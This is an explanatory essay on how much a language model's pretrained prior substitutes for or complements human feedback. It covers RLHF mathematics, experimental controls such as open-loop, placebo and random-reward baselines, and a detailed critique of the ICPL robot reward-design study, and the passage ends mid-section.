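# How much pretrained priors substitute for human feedback

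## What does it mean for a prior to substitute for feedback?

Most modern AI systems learn in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict a very large body of data, usually text. Developers then improve it with feedback, which is any signal about how good the model's own attempts are, such as a human preference, a correction, a score or a reward. Researchers cannot tell from the finished system alone which stage produced a given ability, so they run experiments to separate the effects of the two stages.

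In *ICPL*, for example, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a task and the code of a simulated robot's environment. The model wrote six reward functions, which are short programs that score the robot's movements, and a standard learning algorithm trained one robot on each. Volunteers watched videos of the six robots and picked the best and the worst. The language model then received the reward functions behind those two, labeled good and bad, and wrote six new ones. The robots improved over several rounds.

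That improvement alone doesn't show how much the volunteers' feedback helped. The language model was presumably trained on plenty of robotics code, and it might have written a better program on its tenth or twentieth try without any feedback. Or the volunteers may have supplied information missing from its training text, namely what they wanted the movement to look like.

### Pretraining, preferences and rewards

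The prior is what a model brings to a task before it gets any feedback on that task. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. For such a model, the probability distribution π₀(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x is a fair summary of the prior. The model generates an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens gives π₀(y|x). Pretraining shapes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the token that really came next in the training text tends to get a high probability.

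*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so a model that is good at the first isn't automatically good at the second. Somebody has to convey which of the many possible answers are wanted. Few people can write that down as a formula, but most can make a preference comparison, which means looking at two attempts and saying which is better.

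Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested how much a system could learn from human comparisons without a pretrained language model. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. The robots and game players learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. This can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could judge by hand, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the contractors' choices and used it to supply the reward. Between thirty minutes and five hours of human time was enough to learn most of the tasks.

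The usual recipe for a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

Here r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted comparison (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

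Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on such a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained the reward model on these rankings. They then trained the model on another 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its outputs.

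Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such tasks. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right.

### How feedback reaches a model

RLHF and RLVR both change the model's weights, so their effect persists in every later use of the model. They also compress the feedback heavily. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they preserve. Some train the model on the full text of a critique, while preference training reduces the judgement to a single number.

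Feedback can also arrive as text in the model's context, the material it reads before it answers. The weights stay as they were, and the effect goes when the text goes. The language model in the robot study learned about the volunteers' choices in this way and no other. (The simulated robots did have their weights trained, but on the reward functions, and they never received the volunteers' verdicts directly.)

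The remaining route is selection, which changes neither the weights nor the context. In best-of-n selection, the model makes n attempts and a judge, human or automatic, keeps the one that scores highest. The result depends on how likely the prior makes a good answer. If each attempt is good with probability 0.4, ten attempts contain at least one good answer more than 99% of the time. With a probability of 0.001, that falls to about 1%, and even a perfect judge has no good answer to pick in the remaining cases.

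*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theorem. It defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, and proves that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n selection to succeed. It also finds that average next-token prediction error, the usual measure of pretraining success, can be a poor guide to coverage, because an average reveals little about rare answers and the good answer may be rare.

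### The optimum of RLHF

Selection shows how the prior limits feedback when the weights stay fixed. For weight updates there is a formula that does the same job. Suppose a developer trains a model π purely to maximise reward. The best it can do is put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and fluency and variety disappear. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for leaving the base model:

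maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving away. (In practice π₀ is often the model after it has imitated demonstrations, as with InstructGPT, and the mathematics is the same.) The best possible π has an exact form:

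π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an instance of Bayes' rule, which revises a prior probability by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and rescaling. In the formula, the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. A large β makes the evidence weak and the update small. As β approaches zero, the reward comes to override everything in the prior except probabilities of exactly zero.

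For example, suppose the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other, with β = 0.5. The reward then multiplies the weight of every good answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the base model gives a good answer with probability 0.4, the new probability is 0.4 × 7.4 divided by (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6), or about 0.83. If the base model does so with probability 0.001, the same reward raises it only to about 0.007. The difference comes from the prior, since the feedback is equally accurate and equally strong in both cases.

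If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, every answer to a prompt has the same expected reward. Then exp(r/β) is the same for every answer, so Z(x) cancels it and π* equals π₀. Random rewards therefore don't change the optimum. But some models score higher on mathematics after training on random rewards, so real training must have effects that the optimum doesn't capture.

The formula is an imperfect guide to real training runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some regularities in RLHF runs, such as how reward grows with distance from the base model. The formula also assumes that training will find the good answers, but a model that produces a good answer once in a thousand tries will seldom be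 rewarded for it.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes the other worth less, and complements if it makes the other worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies this idea to information. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, since neither alone reveals much about rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

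The same definitions apply to a pretrained model. Prior and feedback are substitutes on a task if feedback adds less as the prior improves, and complements if it adds more. Chen and Waggoner define the value of information relative to a particular decision, so the same two signals can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. We have no reason to expect a single answer for prior and feedback either.

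The RLHF formula already yields both. The table keeps the reward and the β of the worked example and varies only the prior.

| Prior probability of a good answer | Probability at the RLHF optimum | Gain from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.085 |

A better prior makes the feedback more valuable until the prior reaches about 0.27. Beyond that, improving the prior makes the feedback less valuable because there is less left to fix. The turning point depends on β, but for any fixed β, the value of the feedback rises and then falls as the prior improves.

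In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed a model's prior directly to test whether a stronger prior makes feedback more effective. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to produce a film quotation, with an all-or-nothing reward. The model produced the quotation 0.48% of the time before reinforcement learning and 10% after. When it was given extra training on the quotation beforehand, it started at 14% and reached 98.7%. When it was first trained against the quotation, it started at zero and stayed there. The method and the reward were the same in all three runs, so the prior accounts for the difference, and on this task it clearly complemented the feedback.

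Models with a weak prior improved much more with richer feedback. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, the unaltered model rose from 0.48% to nearly 50%. On a competition maths problem, a larger Qwen model went from about 4% to only 10% when rewarded for the right final answer, but to 92% when a judge also rewarded five intermediate steps. So a weak prior does not set a fixed limit on what a model can learn. But the person who set up the judge already had the solution, and the reward gave the model a good part of it. Both tasks are also toy examples, a single sentence and a single problem, which makes the prior measurable but limits how far the result applies.

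Substitution is easiest to see on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the language model in the robot study wrote a working reward function before anyone had judged a video.

### Why the division matters

Human labels take money and time. A developer who knows where the prior already covers a task can use human annotators' time on other tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimated its own cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated preference pair, and the effort took roughly nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) assumed about $1.30 per human sample and compared human and machine-generated preference data on the same budget. The synthetic data led early on, and the human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarization.

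A high final score is also poor evidence that a training method's feedback did much, because a new technique applied to a strong base model will produce a strong model even if the technique adds little. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured final accuracy and improvement separately for two base models, problem by problem. Signals available before reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of the explainable variation in final accuracy, but for only 30% and 24% of the explainable variation in how much accuracy improved on each problem. The base model's success rate correlated only weakly with improvement, at 0.19 and 0.29. A rise and fall like the one in the table would weaken such a correlation, though there may be other reasons for it.

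Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values at large. Even that may overstate the group's influence. One common view of post-training, which a guide from the publisher Manning calls "elicitation", is that the base model already contains much of the ability and later training draws it out. If the same is true of values, the forty contractors mostly chose among tendencies the model had already learned from its pretraining text, and the people who selected that text influenced InstructGPT's behavior more than the phrase "human feedback" suggests.

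## Which comparisons separate the prior from the feedback?

To separate the prior from the feedback, researchers have to change the feedback while keeping everything else the same. This is difficult because a model that receives feedback usually also gets more attempts, a longer prompt, more computing time and someone to pick its best result. Each of these can raise the score even if the model learns nothing from the feedback, and no single control removes them all.

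### A single attempt

The simplest control is the zero-shot baseline, in which the model works from the task description alone. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, asked a language model to choose the settings for fine-tuning a neural network that simulates physical equations. The model had twenty trials and saw the resulting error after each one. It beat random search in all 36 runs, but that doesn't by itself show that it used the feedback well, because its typical first choice, made before it had seen any error, was already better than 91.7% of the randomly chosen settings.

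That baseline measures what the model does but may not explain why. When Chan and Mora Jimenez told the model it was dealing with one equation rather than another, the typical learning rate in its first choice doubled, but they detected no effect on the other eleven settings. They warn that a good first choice doesn't imply knowledge of the physics.

A closed loop also tends to differ from a single attempt in several ways at once. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, a simulated player must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Players trained on the model's first reward function succeeded 58.3% of the time, rising to 97.6% after up to three rounds of feedback and revision. But the revision prompts also contained a list of common mistakes in reward design. The list drew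 on an audit of reward functions written by a language model, but it stayed the same whatever the current attempt got wrong, so the one-shot prompt could have included it too.

Wang and colleagues then gave both versions the same list and a full description of the environment. The one-shot score rose to 79.2%, compared with 94.6% for the version with feedback. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between one-shot and revised functions was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

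### As many attempts as the loop

The number of attempts can matter more than the prompt. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 30, this is about 96%. So a closed loop that makes thirty attempts could look far better than a zero-shot baseline of 10% even if the feedback had no effect on the model's outputs.

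An open-loop baseline removes this advantage by making the same number of attempts without feedback. In the robot study, Yu and colleagues had the language model write thirty reward functions without feedback, to match the closed loop's five rounds of six. The closed loop still scored higher on most tasks.

Researchers have to run this baseline because the formula alone can mislead. If a model's average success rate is 10%, it could be succeeding one time in ten on every task, so that thirty attempts solve 96% of the tasks. But it could also be solving a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never, and thirty attempts would still solve only 10%.

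Researchers who compare methods with and without feedback also have to decide what counts as the budget. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) budgeted $20 per method for each of nine mathematical problems. One method, ShinkaEvolve, shows a language model its earlier programs and asks for better ones. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four of the nine problems, though they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. The prompts have to match too. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three without them.

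Differences in training time can also affect the comparison. The closed loop of Wang and colleagues used up to 4,500 practice episodes, while the one-shot version used 3,000. Giving the one-shot version 4,500 episodes made no difference on DoorKey. On a harder task, KeyCorridor, it raised success from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing more than 40% of the gap to the loop's 86.7%. On a simulated one-legged robot, extra training with the standard reward scored 882 points, compared with the loop's 525.

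### Feedback without its information

Even at a matched budget, an open-loop model doesn't review its own work. A placebo prompts it to do so without giving it real feedback. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), a model judged whether messages were lies and revised its verdicts after reading comments from GPT-4. Replacing the comments with "No feedback." removed most of the gain but left a slight improvement, which presumably came from the second look.

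Feedback sometimes does no better than a placebo. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise a system that ranks candidates for laboratory tests. Random revisions produced rankings about as good, and so did a single recommendation from the model with no further feedback. These results give no sign that the repeated feedback helped, though they don't prove that the methods are equivalent.

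Shuffled feedback is a stricter placebo because it has the same form as real feedback. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested a system in which a language model chooses genes to switch off, sees which choices had the desired effect, and chooses again. For the control, they paired each gene with another gene's result, which kept the overall set of results the same but removed the link between each choice and its outcome. The models they tested found about as many genes with the desired effect either way, although *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) has since found that newer models do worse without the outcomes.

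Shuffled feedback is false information, which can be worse than no information. Suppose a model scores 50 without feedback, 60 with real feedback and 40 with shuffled feedback, because it follows whatever feedback it gets. Its score is 20 points higher with real feedback than with shuffled feedback, but only 10 points higher than with none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), which studies models that look up evidence with tools, deals with this by comparing faithful evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence. The model goes through the same loop with the same tools even when it gets no evidence, so the loop itself can't explain the difference.

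What a comparison shows also depends on whether it measures the model's decisions or its results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a "random-label test" that a model passes only if shuffling the labels changes its selections. The model studied by Chan and Mora Jimenez would pass, because reassigning the scores changed its next choice in all 18 runs. Changing only the format of a score, from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2, had no comparable effect. But a model can react to feedback without benefiting from it, and Chan and Mora Jimenez don't claim that the reactions improved the results.

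*When Does Feedback Help?* (2026) adds two tests for a system that designs electrical experiments on cells. The first checks whether feedback improves an independent outcome, and the second checks whether the system beats a simpler rule that also adapts. On one task, feedback changed the system's actions and produced a tiny improvement, but a simple threshold rule chose the same actions.

In reinforcement learning, the matching control is a random reward. The training procedure, prompts and number of weight updates stay the same, but a coin toss decides each reward. The toss carries no information about which answers are right, so any systematic gain must come from the training procedure acting on the prior. Gideoni and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues that traces some apparent advances in reasoning to such gains. A method's developers should therefore compare the model's score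 after training with the real reward to its score after training with a random one, as well as to its starting score.

However, rewarding answers by coin flip may produce more frequent rewards than the real check does, which could also affect training. Shuffling the real rewards among answers to the same question preserves both their frequency and the information about which questions are hard.

### Noisy labels

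A control with noisy labels removes only part of the information in the feedback. Suppose a substitute for human labels, such as the model's own judgements, is right 80% of the time. Researchers take an equal number of correct labels and flip 20% of them at random, so both sets have the same accuracy. If training on the substitute labels produces a worse model than training on the randomly corrupted set, the likely reason is the pattern of errors in the substitute labels.

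Random labeling errors do little harm. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average gap between them is 1. Flipping 20% of the labels gives right answers an average of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.2, so the gap shrinks to 0.6, but right answers still earn more. At a flip rate of 50%, the gap vanishes and the labels become a random reward. More labels will average out random errors, but they won't correct a consistent bias. If a judge always prefers longer answers, more labels only teach the model to write longer answers.

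Two sets of labels can have the same overall accuracy but contain errors on different questions. A judge may be reliable on easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, while randomly flipping labels adds errors to both at the same rate. Researchers can correct for this by matching accuracy separately at each level of difficulty.

### Weakening the prior

The opposite approach is to keep the feedback and change the prior. Clay and colleagues did this by training a model to favor or avoid a film quotation before reinforcement learning. Disguising a familiar task is easier. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) asked models to find the best points of standard mathematical test functions. When a model recognized a function by name, its distance from the best possible score tended to fall by several orders of magnitude. When the function was disguised by relabeling the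 inputs and rescaling the outputs, models that recognized it improved much more slowly.

Researchers can also invent tasks, which weakens the prior without removing it. *WATERFALL* (2026) randomizes the layouts of its simulated worlds and gives the model little descriptive information. In one world, Medusa's Revenge, the player needs a key to open a second chamber. A model can't have memorized the layout, but if its pretraining data included text about video games, it will still associate keys with opening things.

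A third option is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. It has the same design but has seen less data. It is also likely to be worse at reading feedback and writing working code, so feedback may help it less for reasons unrelated to its prior knowledge of the task. Disguises can also make feedback harder to interpret. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of optimization by language models, concludes that feedback helps where a model's prior is dense and can destabilize it where the prior is sparse. If so, changing the prior can also change the effect of feedback.

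### Why no single percentage is right

This creates a problem for anyone who wants to know what share of an improvement came from feedback. Here are some invented scores for a model with and without each ingredient:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No prior** | 10 | 40 |
| **Prior** | 60 | 70 |

Together, the prior and the feedback add 60 points. If the prior comes first, it adds 50 and the feedback adds the remaining 10, or 17% of the gain. If the feedback comes first, it adds 30, or 50%. The feedback's average over the two orders, called its Shapley value, is 20 points, or 33%.

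All three percentages follow correctly from the same four scores, but they differ because the effects of the prior and feedback overlap. The prior alone adds 50 points and feedback alone adds 30, but together they add only 60, so 20 points could have come from either one. Averaging splits those 20 points evenly, which is a reasonable convention, but other splits are equally consistent with the scores. If the score with both were 90 instead of 70, there would be no overlap, and feedback would get 30 of the 80 points whether it was added first or second.

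Interactions in real experiments can be larger. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had a language model improve a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions into twelve categories, whose names appeared only in the feedback. They tested two changes, which were building on the best earlier prompt instead of restarting each round and adding a sentence that told the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. Accuracy was 22.5% with neither change, 37.2% when only building on the best prompt, 31.7% with only the added sentence and 85.6% with both. The added sentence accounts for 15% of the total gain if it is added first and 77% if it is added second. Both changes concern how the model uses feedback, so this experiment doesn't measure the prior, but the same arithmetic would apply to one that did.

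Estimating each factor's share of the variation by changing one factor at a time can give shares above 100%. Wang and colleagues tried to divide the variation in their results between the choice of reward function and the randomness of training. When they varied one while holding the other at a single value, they estimated training randomness's share at 276% and 440% on two robot tasks. When they tested every combination of five reward functions and five training runs, the estimates fell to 23% and 30%, with very wide margins of error.

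The "no prior" row is also hard to fill in practice, because a language model without pretraining can't read a task description or write a program. Yu and colleagues compare their method with systems that learn preferences from scratch, but those systems fit a neural reward model and write no code, so the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the prior.

### Feedback hidden in the baseline

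The "prior, no feedback" score is easier to obtain, but it often includes feedback. In the earlier calculation, thirty attempts contained at least one success 96% of the time, while picking one of the thirty at random works only 10% of the time. The other 86 percentage points come from an evaluator finding a success, and the evaluator's verdicts on the model's attempts are feedback.

The open-loop baseline of Yu and colleagues still uses feedback, because a ground-truth score picks the best of its thirty reward functions. They then report the best of five repeats, so the published number is the best of 150. One task, making a simulated humanoid jump like a person, has no such score, so a volunteer watched the open-loop videos and chose the best one. The comparison is still useful because both methods benefit from selection. It measures how much the model gains from seeing verdicts on its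 attempts, but not how much is gained by using those verdicts to select a winner.

Reporting a single attempt, the best of several attempts and the closed loop separates these effects. Wang and colleagues did this with matched training budgets for the best-of-three and closed-loop versions:

| Task | One attempt | Best of three | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 58.3% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
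| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

Selection alone accounts for 34 of the 39 points gained on DoorKey and for the whole gain on UnlockPickup. The loop has a clear lead only on KeyCorridor, and with ten runs per method, even that 27-point lead could be due to chance.

Yang and Shi also let an evaluator keep the best candidate in their zero-feedback baseline. The baseline scored 100% on a task about date formats, which the model already understood, but still 0% on sorting support tickets into queues whose names it hadn't been given.

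A candidate can also be selected because it was lucky. If a researcher tests thirty programs on thirty questions each, and every program has a true accuracy of 50%, the best score will typically be almost 70%. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in systems that design procedures for answering competition maths questions. The winning designs lost much of their accuracy on new questions and did worse than a simple majority vote. Yang and Shi avoid inflated scores by testing the selected candidate on separate examples.

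Human feedback can also leak into the comparison through the model itself. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. Such a model's "zero-shot" answer includes what it learned from annotators on other tasks, so it doesn't measure the pretrained prior alone. A base model would avoid this leak, but it may continue the text of a request instead of carrying it out, and then its low score is weak evidence of what it knows. Worked examples in the prompt can help, though they also give the model new information about the task. A chat model's zero-shot score is the right baseline for testing whether more feedback would improve that model, but it can't show that pretraining would have made the earlier human feedback unnecessary.

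### Human-made data

One could object that even a base model is full of human input. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this argument about image models that learn without labels. Photographers choose their subjects and tend to center them, and dataset builders choose which pictures to keep. In an ordinary web search for cups, most handles point right. DINO, a widely used family of models, improves with more training images when the images center on objects, but does worse when the images are more generic. Lao concludes that training without labels can still involve human supervision, and asks researchers to state which parts of a method depend on which assumptions about the data. The argument seems at least as strong for language models, whose training text was mostly written by people.

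I think the objection is right about who deserves credit, but the comparison is still valid. Both versions of the model benefit from the human work that went into the pretraining data. A developer deciding whether to hire annotators needs to know how much new feedback would improve the existing model on this task. In the invented example, the improvement is 10 points, whoever deserves credit for the first 60. It may be much larger on a task that people have rarely written about, because the pretraining data would cover less of it.

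## When a language model writes the reward function, what do human preferences add?

Robot training is a good place to measure what annotators add, because most tasks come with a score that a computer can calculate. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and a good one is hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

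A language model can write a plausible reward function in seconds. Human feedback might then help the model reach a goal that a program can measure, such as running fast, or specify a goal that no program can measure, such as running in a way that looks natural. The evidence for these two uses is quite different.

### How ICPL works

Yu and colleagues' robot study uses a method called In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL). In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six reward functions and replaces any that crash. A person then picks the best and worst robots, and the next prompt includes those choices.

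In each round, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing the best of the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

The prompt also contains automatically generated feedback. Each reward function is a sum of components, such as a bonus for speed and a penalty for jerky movement, and the prompt lists how the value of each component changed during training. It also includes the same record for good functions from earlier rounds (the "reward trace") and a second language model's description of how each good function differed from the one before. GPT-4 has instructions to build on the good example and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component whose value barely moved. So the person's choice shows which robot was better, and the training statistics give hints about what to change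 in the code.

In most of the experiments, a computer replaced the human evaluator and used the task's own score to pick the best and worst robots. GPT-4 never received the scores themselves. Yu and colleagues then repeated five tasks with volunteers, who judged the robots only from videos.

The table compares these with PEBBLE, an older method that fits a neural reward model to comparisons and doesn't use a language model. Each cell gives the best score from five experiments, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

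| Task | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | OpenLoop | ICPL, simulated preferences | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −1.19 (0.14) | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |
| Ant | 5.99 (2.47) | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 3.67 (1.32) | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 (0.03) | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
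| AllegroHand | 0.15 (0.03) | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

The Quadcopter score is the negative of the distance from a target, so zero is perfect. The Ant and Humanoid scores are running speeds. The score for each of the two hand tasks is the number of times in a row the hand turns an object to the right orientation.

OpenLoop accounts for the largest share of the lead over PEBBLE. On ShadowHand, OpenLoop beats PEBBLE by 9.2 points, simulated preferences add another 3.8, and real people add 1.3. On Ant, the corresponding figures are 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8. Increasing PEBBLE's comparisons to 15,000 brought it to 8.5 on Ant, still below OpenLoop, and left it at about 0.25 on ShadowHand. PEBBLE's different algorithm is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

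On three other tasks the model needed no feedback. On two of them, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and a ball on a table (BallBalance), PEBBLE also got the top score with 49 comparisons, so they are weak tests of the prior. The third, opening a cabinet door (Franka), is a better test. Out of a perfect score of 1, OpenLoop scored 0.9999, while PEBBLE scored 0.05 with 49 comparisons and 0.86 with 15,000. Here the prior replaced thousands of human judgements, although an automatic score was still used to pick OpenLoop's best attempt.

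### How solid is the gain?

Reporting the best of five experiments favors methods whose results vary more, and OpenLoop's results vary more than ICPL's on all five tasks in the table. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five is about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. Subtracting that gives rough averages on Ant of 6.6 for OpenLoop, 10.1 for ICPL with simulated preferences and 10.7 for ICPL with real people. On ShadowHand the figures are 6.6, 11.0 and 9.7. The typical benefit of the loop on these two tasks is therefore probably larger than the published scores suggest, but the standard deviations are uncertain because each comes from only five experiments.

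The results on the other tasks are less convincing. Yu and colleagues write that real preferences beat OpenLoop on three of the five tasks, although their table shows higher scores for real preferences on all five. They may have discounted Humanoid and AllegroHand, where the leads are only 0.09 and 0.26 points. But the Quadcopter lead is also tiny compared with the spread between experiments, so only Ant and ShadowHand show a clear lead.

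Even there, the comparison with real people has a confound. The volunteers worked with GPT-4o, while the simulated experiments used an older version of GPT-4. The OpenLoop scores are identical in both sets of results, so they presumably come from the older model. Some of the volunteers' apparent contribution could therefore come from GPT-4o's stronger prior. The volunteers also had a disadvantage, because they chose each experiment's final robot by eye, while OpenLoop's was chosen using the true score.

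Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to find out which ones matter. They describe OpenLoop as the worst of these versions, but on four of the nine tasks another version scored lower. On Anymal, where a four-legged robot follows velocity commands and a perfect score is zero, OpenLoop got −0.016 and ICPL without the reward trace got −0.387. Chance is enough to explain this gap, since the standard deviations on this task run from 0.26 to 0.50, though incomplete feedback might also be worse than none.

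One version dropped the reward trace, the descriptions of differences and the bad example, leaving only the good function and the values of its components. It scored 11.97 on Ant and 13.66 on ShadowHand, about the same as full ICPL. Picking the worst video takes up 20 of the 49 comparisons, and on these two tasks that effort made no visible difference. (On Franka the same version scored only 0.51, so the bad example may sometimes help.)

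Every closed-loop version of ICPL kept the component values of the good function. GPT-4 might improve a reward function by reading these training statistics even if the person had picked the function at random. Ma and colleagues found that such statistics are valuable in Eureka, a similar system that relies on automatic scores. When they reduced the feedback to the score alone, performance on one set of tasks fell by an average of 28.6%. The ICPL experiments did not test the full loop with the good and bad labels assigned at random, so they show that the loop as a whole helps, but not how much of the help comes from the preferences.

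### Could GPT-4 have memorized the answers?

The tasks come from IsaacGym, a public simulator whose code includes expert-written reward functions. Ma and colleagues, who used the same tasks, point out that IsaacGym was released around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. They also compared Eureka's reward functions with the experts' and found mostly weak correlations, especially on hard tasks. Both points are evidence against the model simply having copied the experts' reward functions.

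The dates don't rule out subtler help from pretraining. Ant, Humanoid and Cartpole are much older than IsaacGym, and the model could have seen reward code published for them in earlier simulators. The experiments with volunteers used GPT-4o, a newer model, so the argument from dates doesn't apply to them.

Yu and colleagues reply that a model that had memorized the right function would have produced it in OpenLoop. That is a good argument against complete recall, but partial recall is still possible and would have raised OpenLoop's score, leaving less for feedback to improve. Feedback might add more than it did here on a task the model had never seen, provided the model could still make sense of the task.

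### What a volunteer's choice contains

One volunteer's Humanoid run illustrates how much information a preference carries. The first six robots had true scores between 0.2 and 5.9, which the volunteer didn't know. The volunteer ruled out two robots that mostly spun around, then tried to judge the speed of the rest by how quickly they left the field. Because the two fastest ran in slightly different directions, the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9. The robots chosen in the five rounds scored 4.5, 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0, so the robots improved despite some mistaken choices.

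The published code from this run also contains an error that nobody could have spotted in a video. A term meant to penalize force has the form −0.01 · exp(−force/T), where T is a constant. The term equals −0.01 at zero force and rises towards zero as force grows, so the robot gets a slightly higher reward for using more force. The terms for unnatural poses and large actions have the same flaw. All three errors remained after five rounds of feedback. They did little harm because their weights never exceeded 0.02, but they show that choosing between videos doesn't identify which line of code is wrong.

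On tasks like this one, human preferences are a noisy substitute for a score the computer can already calculate. Preferences from real people led to worse results than simulated ones on four of the five tasks, and to about the same results on Quadcopter. Yu and colleagues also ran Eureka, which gives GPT-4 the actual scores, with the same number of reward functions. It reached 10.86 on Ant and 11.53 on ShadowHand, in the same range as ICPL. So the model seems to do about as well with rankings as with exact scores, and the rankings don't have to come from a person.

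### Systems that need no annotators

Language models often write good reward functions before receiving any feedback. In *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie and colleagues found that generated reward code matched or beat expert code on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. They then used human feedback to improve the results.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, used no feedback rounds at all. In a single call, GPT-4o splits a task into subtasks and writes a function Φ that estimates the robot's progress. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it earns

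γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

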